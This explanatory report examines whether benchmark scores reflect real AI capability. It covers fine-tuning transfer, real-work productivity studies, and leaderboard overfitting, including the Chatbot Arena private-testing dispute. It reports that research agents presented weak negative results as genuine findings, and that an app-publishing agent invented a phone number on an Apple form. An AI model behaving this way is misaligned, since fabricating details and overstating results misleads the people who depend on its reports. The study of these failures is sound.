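| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
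| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Fine-tuning on bug fixes raised Skywork-SWE's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 38.0%, but did not make the model better at fixing bugs when the task took another form. On the Django tasks, its success rate rose from 64.1% to 68.8% for generation but fell from 60.2% to 57.7% for completion (nine fewer of the 359 methods) and from 47.4% to 41.8% for repair (20 fewer). Its score on LiveCodeBench also fell, from 28.2% to 27.3%.

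Of the 28 comparisons outside SWE-bench, 18 showed declines and ten showed gains. The researchers ran each model once, always taking its most probable next token, so the smallest differences may mean nothing. Six of the seven models improved at generation, but only one improved at completion and only one at repair.

Some of the largest declines occurred because models gave answers in the wrong format. SWE-agent-LM-7B fell from 52.9% to 5.9% on generation, mostly because it wrapped its code in unwanted markup or indented it wrongly. OpenHands LM 32B also sometimes failed to follow the instructions. The other five models had nine gains and 11 declines, with an average change of about −1 point, while their average gain on SWE-bench was 26 points. These results are good evidence that the training did not improve performance on these tasks, but weak evidence that it did general harm.

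The models had partly learned how to work through an agent program, which lets a model open files, edit them and run commands. When Shibaev and colleagues ran the generation task through such a program with a limit of ten steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 39.6% and its starting model only 8.6%. Without the program, they solved 66.6% and 64.1% respectively. Fine-tuning had greatly improved how well the model used the program but had done little for how well it wrote code. Someone who plans to use that program would benefit, but the improvement might not appear in a tool that completes code as a programmer types.

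The team then fine-tuned two of the starting models on each Django task in turn, using 3,180 other methods. All six fine-tuned models improved at their own task, by 5 to 23 points. On the tasks they had not practised, including LiveCodeBench, scores fell in 13 cases and rose in five. The larger model's repair score fell from 47.4% to 24.5% after it was trained on completion, even though both tasks came from the same codebase. The team used one reasonable training approach and did not search for the best one, so a different approach might have transferred better to other tasks.

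### Agents trained in a single environment

DeepSWE-Preview was the only one of the seven models with more gains than declines outside SWE-bench. Its developers used reinforcement learning, but they also started from a different model, so the training method may not explain the gains. Two studies from 2026 studied reinforcement learning more directly by training agents in one simulated environment and testing them in others.

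In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used Meta's 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B and four environments. In WebShop, an agent looks for a suitable product in an online shop, and in Sokoban, it solves a puzzle by pushing a box to a target. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores by typing commands, and in SciWorld, it does similar tasks in a laboratory.

The original model almost always failed at WebShop and SciWorld, so the researchers first prepared two starting versions. They gave one a little reinforcement learning in WebShop and trained the other on examples of WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. They then trained each version in one environment at a time and repeated every run with three random seeds.

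Agents' success rates rose by 20 to 61 percentage points in the environment they were trained in. In the other environments, success rates fell in 16 of 18 comparisons and rose by only 1.5 and 0.3 points in the other two. One agent trained in ALFWorld improved from 21.9% to 82.5% there but fell from 18.0% to 10.0% in SciWorld, where the tasks are similar. Training in Sokoban, which looks nothing like SciWorld's laboratory work, reduced the SciWorld score less, to 13.0%.

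Liu and colleagues suggest that agents keep more of their other skills when the training environment shows them more information and demands longer plans. They call the evidence indicative, and four environments are too few to establish this. They tested part of the idea by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agents saw during training. These agents usually scored higher in the other environments than agents given ordinary training, but in 14 of 15 comparisons they still did worse than before reinforcement learning.

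Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found more transfer. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, using WebShop, ALFWorld and three other environments: SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, where it makes items in the game Minecraft; and BabyAI, where it carries out instructions in a simple grid world. The table gives the larger model's scores, with its training environment on the left.

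| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Across both models, 28 of the 40 scores in unfamiliar environments rose and 12 fell. On average, scores there rose by 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger, less than a tenth of their gains of 51 and 41 points in the environments they had trained in.

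In the best case of transfer, training in SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. A plausible explanation is that the model learned a search skill required in both environments. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box, while the trained one searched for the key details and picked out the relevant results.

Training in BabyAI instead lowered the larger model's WebShop score to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list of permitted actions that BabyAI supplies at every step. That can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training.

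The two studies disagree about whether agents usually get better or worse outside their training environment, which may be partly because the agents had different starting points. Liu and colleagues' agents had already received some training in WebShop, and half of them in ALFWorld and SciWorld too, so they had recently learned skills that they could lose. The studies also used different models and scoring rules. In both, the gains in the training environment were far larger than any average gain elsewhere.

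### Developers who train for many tasks

Fairly narrow training can sometimes improve performance on other kinds of tasks. *DSGym* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned only on general data analysis, also improved on a benchmark of scientific analysis. In *Skill2Env* (2026), a fine-tuned agent beat its starting model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 under four agent programs, so the gain did not depend on one program. However, all four results come from the same benchmark.

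Results for reinforcement learning vary just as much. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared models' scores on 16 tests before and after this training. One model improved on 15 of them. Another gained 33 points on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but fell from 64% to 7% on TabFact, where models judge whether statements about a table are true. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model was probably failing to answer in the required form.

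A stronger argument for treating broad high scores as a sign of general ability is that companies train the leading models on a wide range of tasks, and successive models improve on many tests at once. Shibaev and colleagues accept that gains across many benchmarks are better evidence of real improvement than a gain on SWE-bench alone. Their Django tests partly support this view. GPT-5 beat OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.1 by 8 points at generation, 13 at completion and 18 at repair. Google's models improved less evenly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 27 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro at completion but 7 points lower at repair.

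Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests one way broad training could help. After training in WebShop, the starting version that had learned from ALFWorld examples lost 22% of its ALFWorld success rate, while the version without them lost 58%. On Sokoban, for which neither version had examples, the first version lost 36% and the other improved very slightly. The examples protected the skills they covered, possibly at the expense of Sokoban. A developer who covers many kinds of task might therefore avoid most of the losses seen in these studies. Xi and colleagues did get strong results in all five environments by training on them together.

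None of these studies can show that a leading model's broad gains came from preparing for each test separately. The models that got worse at other tasks had at most 32 billion parameters and were trained mainly on one kind of task. Larger models may transfer more of what they learn to other tasks, but there is little evidence on the effect of size. The 32-billion-parameter version of SWE-agent-LM followed the required format much better than the 7-billion version, but Xi and colleagues found almost the same average transfer at both sizes they tested.

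Broad gains don't prove transfer either, since separate preparation for each test would also produce them. To distinguish transfer from preparation, testers need tasks that nobody has prepared the model for. The Django tasks were new, but the code behind them had been public since 2022, and a large model may remember some of it. Developers also train models to write, complete and repair code, so GPT-5's gains on those tasks could have come from general ability, direct practice or both.

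## Do models with high scores do poorly in real work?

Results from real work can help to show what high scores mean, but they are not easy to interpret. If a model does well on coding tests and the programmers who use it finish no sooner, there are at least three possible explanations:

- Gaming: the developer raised the score by means that added little to the model's ability at the job.
- A narrow test: the score is honest, but the job includes things the test leaves out, such as following a project's unwritten conventions.
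- A bottleneck: the model does its part well, but something else absorbs the gain. People may lack the time to review its output, for example, or customers may not want more of the product.

If gaming is to blame, the model should do poorly even on new tasks like those in the test. If the test is too narrow, the model should manage those tasks but fail at other parts of the job. If a bottleneck is limiting output, experts who inspect the model's work should find it good even where output has barely grown. Few studies check all three, and more than one explanation can be true.

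### Trials with experienced programmers

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 programmers as they completed 246 tasks on mature open-source projects. The programmers had worked on these projects for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

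Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Their mistake is a reason to distrust surveys in which people report how much time AI saves them.

The trial timed people working with a model, so all three explanations fit the result. The models may have done well on coding tests partly by memorising old fixes, which would not help with new ones. They may have written working code that fell short of the project's standards, leaving the programmer to tidy it up. Or they may have written good code that took longer to request and check than an expert on the project would have taken to write it.

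METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group of 57 programmers. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial, and these ten now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but both estimates point towards a speed-up.

METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the trial measured, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some programmers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which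 may have deterred people. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to allow for the missing people and tasks and produced a speed-up of 20%. It deliberately uses assumptions that favour a high figure and does not offer 20% as a best guess. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but METR calls its newer data only very weak evidence of how much has changed.

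### How many passing fixes would a project accept?

METR also tested more directly whether a coding score overstates what a model can do. In a real project, a fix that passes SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests would also have to satisfy a maintainer, one of the programmers who decide which changes to accept. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes). The fixes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each fix.

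The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader, compared with 35 points lower before it. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' fixes that passed the tests.

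Some of the rejected fixes were wordy or ignored the project's style. The hidden tests do not check for either, so they are narrower than the job. Other fixes broke unrelated code or failed to solve the reported problem, so the benchmark had credited the model with work it had not done. This inflates the score as gaming would, although weak tests could cause it without any special training. A bottleneck cannot explain the difference, because the maintainers judged each fix directly.

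The opposite error, where the grader rejects a good fix, seems to have been rare. The maintainers reviewed failed fixes for 27 problems and found an acceptable fix for only one problem. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found faulty tests in many more problems, but it examined problems that a strong model often failed. A faulty test also doesn't lower a model's score if the model's fix was wrong anyway.

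METR does not conclude that the models cannot do acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the complaints about style. Newer models may also do better. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than the benchmark score, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR counted only models that had been the best of their time.

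### More code and fewer extra releases

Company records cover a longer period than these trials. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the earlier level.

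AI was responsible for only part of this. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They estimate that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level for a developer with typical usage in April 2026. This is their main estimate. Two other methods gave smaller average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

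Engineers who know what their employer counts can game the count, just as a model's developer can game a benchmark. The easiest way would be to split the same work into more pull requests, but He et al. found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. Output hardly changed when the company announced its target. It rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. These checks make gaming unlikely, but as He et al. say, they do not show how much the extra code was worth.

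Review became a bottleneck because pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many. The company coped largely by having people check less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic review by AI spread from 19% to 84% of pull requests. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, which suggests that quality did not fall suddenly, though this measure would miss faults that take longer to appear.

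Starting to use AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. METR's first trial used mature projects, which may partly explain why its result was so different. Conditions at the company were unusually good for AI, with no limits on what engineers could spend on the tools, and He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound. Even so, an increase of this size is hard to explain if high coding scores come from gaming alone.

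Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the gains through to finished software. They combined public records from the code-hosting site GitHub with data on AI use by more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared their later output. The table shows output after developers adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

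| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. A simplified version of one stage, giving the two equal weight, is

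Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Here A is the output of the earlier stage, H is human effort, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. Their estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If A and H both start at 1, Y is also 1. Doubling A alone raises Y to only 1.21, and even an unlimited amount of A cannot raise it above 1.26. However much code a team has, people still have to test it, approve it and decide what to release.

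The pattern fits a bottleneck, but it would look similar if much of the extra code were poor or unnecessary. Figures from four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, are ambiguous in the same way. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after release has not risen in any of the four marketplaces. A larger share of new apps fail to reach even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues say that the additional apps may be of low quality or that people may need more time to discover them, and that they cannot tell which from their data. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use.

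### Two tests built from paid work

Another approach is to make the test more like a job. OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, uses tasks that professionals in 44 occupations created from their own work. Experts compare the model's result with a professional's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in 70.9% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, which also compares models with paid professionals, the same model succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

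Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built this second test from 240 freelance projects, most of which they bought from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include animation, architecture, game design and data analysis. Each consists of a client's brief, any files needed, and the freelancer's finished work. The freelancers took a mean of 28.9 hours per project and a median of 11.5. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. They agree with one another more than 94% of the time.

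The scores differ partly because the benchmarks test different kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as common to many professions, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Much of the Remote Labor Index involves visual design, sound or specialised file formats. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed long real-world tests and found that agents were strong on well-organised coding tasks but unreliable when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out some work that suits language models, such as back-end programming, because the evaluators could not easily judge it.

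Longer projects also give a model more chances to fail, and a client may refuse a whole project because of one serious flaw. If a project had ten independent parts and a model did each acceptably 71% of the time, it would get all ten right about 3% of the time. Real projects do not divide so neatly, but the example shows how a model can do most short tasks well and still fail at nearly every long one.

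The scores may also depend on the grader. Kapoor and colleagues point out that many published GDPval results come from GDPval-AA, a version in which a language model grades the work instead of experts. Results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

The most natural reading of the low scores on the Remote Labor Index is that models' high scores elsewhere came from tests that cover less than these projects require. GDPval, for example, can be a good test of shorter office tasks and still provide little evidence of whether a model can produce an animated advertisement. Gaming is unlikely to have distorted the Remote Labor Index itself, since Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the 240 projects private and people grade the results. A bottleneck can't explain the low scores either, because the evaluators inspect the work directly.

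Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. The best score at the benchmark's launch was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newer models also ran in better agent programs, which may explain part of the rise.

Even a much higher score would not show that a model could replace a freelancer. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect models that improve on both tests to become more useful in real work, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to indicate full automation. Freelancers also have to talk with clients to find out what they want, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require this.

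### Research questions without a scoring rule

Open-ended research is harder still to turn into a benchmark because deciding what to measure is part of the job. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

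The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like those of the original authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

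AI reviewers had also warned the agents, raising many of the same objections that the human reviewers later made. Kirgis and colleagues had instructed the agents to get this feedback, and over dozens of rounds the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats to the text, when they needed to replace the experiments.

The best explanation for this result is that the tests are narrower than the job. The agents could not have memorised the answers, because nobody had published them, and there was no bottleneck between the agents' papers and the people who judged them. Kirgis and colleagues cite several experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure, such as the speed of training a small language model. Those agents had a number to improve, whereas a researcher has to notice when an experiment cannot answer the question and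 design a better one.

The sample is small, at two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The comparison was also unequal, because the original authors had spent months on the questions and the agents had six days, although the agents did not use all of that time. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent program and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the first program is less likely to be the cause.

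### Sutskever's explanation

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models did very well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. He suspected that the choice of tasks for reinforcement learning was partly responsible. Developers use nearly all the text they can get in pre-training, but they have to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, and those who want good scores at release take inspiration from the tests. If models also generalise poorly from the tasks they practise, their scores will rise much faster than their performance at other work.

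Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second student to have the better career, and he thinks current models are more like the first.

Some evidence supports this account. The seven coding models that Shibaev and colleagues tested gained far more on SWE-bench than on related tasks. Kapoor and colleagues also note that Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a platform for reinforcement learning.

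Patel suggested one reply in the interview, that developers could train on a wider range of tasks. If that worked, the problem would lie in the current choice of tasks and would shrink as developers added more. Demirer and colleagues' results suggest another. Human stages such as review can limit the economic effect of a capable model, so a small effect is not in itself evidence that the model generalises poorly.

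The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index also counts against a strong version of Sutskever's argument, because developers could not train on its private projects. But they could have commissioned similar projects, and outsiders seldom know which tasks a company trains on.

### Abilities that benchmarks miss

Benchmarks can also make models look less capable than they are. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent capable of a task may still fail it because of an obstacle unrelated to that ability, such as an awkward menu or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Someone running hundreds of tasks cannot step in each time this happens. They also cannot afford to spend $20,000 on each task, which is roughly what it cost to have Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel,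 the core of a widely used operating system.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend adding "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give an agent one or a few long tasks in a realistic setting. People may help the agent past incidental obstacles, and researchers read the records of what it did instead of relying on a single score. The group's first test required an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. This included writing the code, publishing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and getting the app through review.

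The agent succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it lost track of where some login details were. The test cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on developing the app. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms. An employer might well object to that, but a grader that checked only whether the app was in the store would have missed it.

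These evaluations have their own weaknesses. Often the only description of an experiment comes from the people who ran it, with little independent checking. A success also shows that an agent can do a task, but not how often. An agent that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. That one success is useful to a government that wants early warning of what AI may soon do, but a company that needs the task done every day would care more about the 90% failure rate.

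## How large must a test set be to withstand repeated use?

Long projects that experts have to judge are too expensive to rerun for every new version of a model, so developers make most of their choices with automatic tests. They can run such a test thousands of times and keep whichever version scores best. This adaptive reuse can inflate the winner's score even if no version trains on the test items. How large a test must be to prevent that depends on how developers use the scores.

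When a model takes a fresh test once, the only error in its score is sampling error, which depends on which items happen to be in the test. If the model would answer a fraction p of all possible items correctly, its score on n independent items has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). SWE-bench Verified has 500 items, so for a model with a true success rate of 80%, the standard deviation is 1.8 percentage points, and the score will fall within 3.5 points of 80% about 95% of the time. With 10,000 items, it will fall within 0.8 points equally often.

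Two models that take the same test share some of this luck, because a hard batch of items lowers both scores. Suppose two equally good models take a 500-item test, and on 10% of the items one is right and the other is wrong. The standard deviation of the gap between their scores is then 1.4 points. It would be 2.5 points if both had 80% accuracy and their errors were unrelated.

When developers test many models, the luckiest will be further from its true accuracy than a typical one. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound. For a single model, the chance that the score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n), a result known as Hoeffding's inequality. For k models, the chance that at least one score is that wrong is at most k times as large. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives

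ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n).

With probability at least 1 − δ, no score is off by more than ε. The table gives ε in percentage points for δ = 0.05.

| Number of models | 500 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.2 | 3.0 |

The possible error less than doubles when a thousand models are tested instead of one, because the number of models, k, appears only inside a logarithm. Keeping all thousand scores within one point of their true values would take about 53,000 items. The bound holds only if developers fix all the models before seeing any scores, which they rarely do.

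### When each score guides the next attempt

Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) illustrates the danger of reusing data with Freedman's paradox. A researcher wants to predict blood pressure from hundreds of facts about people's diets. She picks the foods that correlate with blood pressure in her data, fits a model using those foods, and checks the model on the same data. Even if no food has any effect, the model can pass a standard significance test, because she used the same data to choose the foods.

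Blum and Hardt describe how far this can go on a site such as Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants submit answers to a test, the organiser keeps the correct answers hidden, and a public leaderboard shows the scores. If the items are yes-or-no questions, a contestant who knows nothing about them can still climb the leaderboard:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score 50% or better.
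3. For each item, choose the answer that most of the remaining lists gave, and submit the result.

Each remaining list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance. The advantage on any one item is tiny, but a majority vote over hundreds of lists adds up these advantages while much of the randomness cancels. The final list's accuracy exceeds 50% by an amount that grows like √(k/n), so the number of attempts matters far more here than when it appeared inside a logarithm.

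By a rough calculation, 1,000 random lists would produce a final list that scores about 79% on a 500-item test or 57% on a 10,000-item test, but still 50% on new items. The final score would therefore be about 29 points too high on the smaller test and 7 points too high on the larger one. For a thousand models fixed in advance, the corresponding limits are about 10 and 2 points. Limiting the final list's excess to one point would take a test of roughly 500,000 items.

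Blum and Hardt simulated this attack on a test of 12,000 items, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The public score rose steadily with the number of attempts, but the final list did no better than chance on the other 8,000 items. Kaggle limited how often contestants could submit and rounded the scores it showed them to five decimal places, but it would have had to round to about 1.6 percentage points to interfere with the attack on 4,000 items.

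A developer could do something similar by accident. If fifty small changes to a training recipe make no real difference, about half of them will raise the score by luck. A developer who keeps all of those may end up with a version that scores much higher on this test without being better on any other.

### Leaderboards that reveal less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, tells contestants only about clear improvements. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as two percentage points, and starts with no best score. For each submission, the organiser then follows these steps:

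1. Calculate the submission's error rate on the test.
2. If it is lower than the best published error rate by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. This becomes the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

An error rate can't fall below zero, so a leaderboard that records only improvements of at least two percentage points can record about 50 at most. After any other submission, contestants learn only that they didn't beat the best score by enough. This limits the number of possible sequences of responses, so Blum and Hardt can apply the bound for fixed models to every model that could be submitted in any of those sequences.

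Let R_t be the published error rate after submission t. With a suitable step size, the Ladder guarantees with high probability that R_t differs from the lowest true error rate among the first t submissions by no more than a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

This holds for every t up to k, however cleverly the contestants use their earlier scores. The required test set size again grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. However, contestants get no accurate score for a submission that fails to improve, and no credit for a real improvement smaller than the step. Some such limitation seems necessary, because earlier research had shown, under a standard assumption about computation, that no practical algorithm can accurately score many more than n² models if each may depend on earlier scores.

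The cube root also makes extra items less valuable, since halving the error takes about eight times as many items. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the rate to 1/n^0.4 by adding randomness to the algorithm, so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many. Blum and Hardt proved that no method can achieve a rate that requires fewer than four times as many.

They also tried a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality. The rankings were very close to Kaggle's, and the few changes in the top ten were too small to be statistically significant. The contestants had barely overfitted, so this test shows that the Ladder does little harm in an honest competition. In the simulated attack, the Ladder kept the error to about what luck would produce among k random lists.

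*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) covers a more general case, in which a researcher wants to check many analyses against the same held-out data. The researcher never sees that data and sends each analysis to a program that runs it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two results are close, the program returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. The method borrows from privacy research, where noise stops people from working out one person's record from published statistics. Here the noise stops the researcher from fitting an analysis to individual held-out items.

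Both methods need an organiser who controls the test. With a public benchmark, developers can calculate exact scores on their own computers as often as they like.

### The best of 27 private variants

Publishing the best of several attempts also inflates a score. Among 27 equally accurate versions of a model, the highest score is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. If each version has a true accuracy of 50% and their chance errors are independent, the highest score will be about 4.5 percentage points too high on a 500-item test and one point too high on a 10,000-item test.

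The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties. Users bring new prompts every day, so nobody can memorise the test, but a score based on a limited number of votes still has sampling error.

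Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test many variants privately and choose which to publish. Meta tested 27 variants before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and Google tested ten between January and March. The researchers saw no private tests by academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

To measure the benefit, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

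LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that any company may test variants privately, as far as capacity allows, and that it published its policy in March 2024. It also points out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can test two equally good models and publish only the higher score gains from this kind of noise.

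The two sides also disagree about how large the gain is. From their simulation, Singh and colleagues report a gain of around 100 points for ten variants in one passage of their paper and 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how widely the researchers assumed variants would differ. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

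A rough calculation gives a figure close to LMArena's for how much luck alone would raise the top score. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard deviation of about six points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good models would score about 14 points too high. The gain is larger with fewer votes. The intervals for the two identical copies extended about 21 points either way, and with that much uncertainty, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good models would also score about 21 points too high.

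New votes gradually remove this error, since the published model keeps competing after its release. LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. A variant that voters actually prefer keeps its advantage as new votes come in. LMArena considers helping companies find such variants a benefit of its tests, and it is, as long as voters prefer them because they are more useful.

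Meta entered a version of Llama 4 called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" in LMArena's rankings, where it placed near the top. LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the model's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this version consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

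Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that when LMArena tested the version Meta had released, it came 32nd, behind older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Luck can't explain such a large drop. The two versions were different models, and more votes for the first would only have measured more precisely how much people liked a model they couldn't download.

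heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that the site had not forbidden customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, was less forgiving. In an interview described in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

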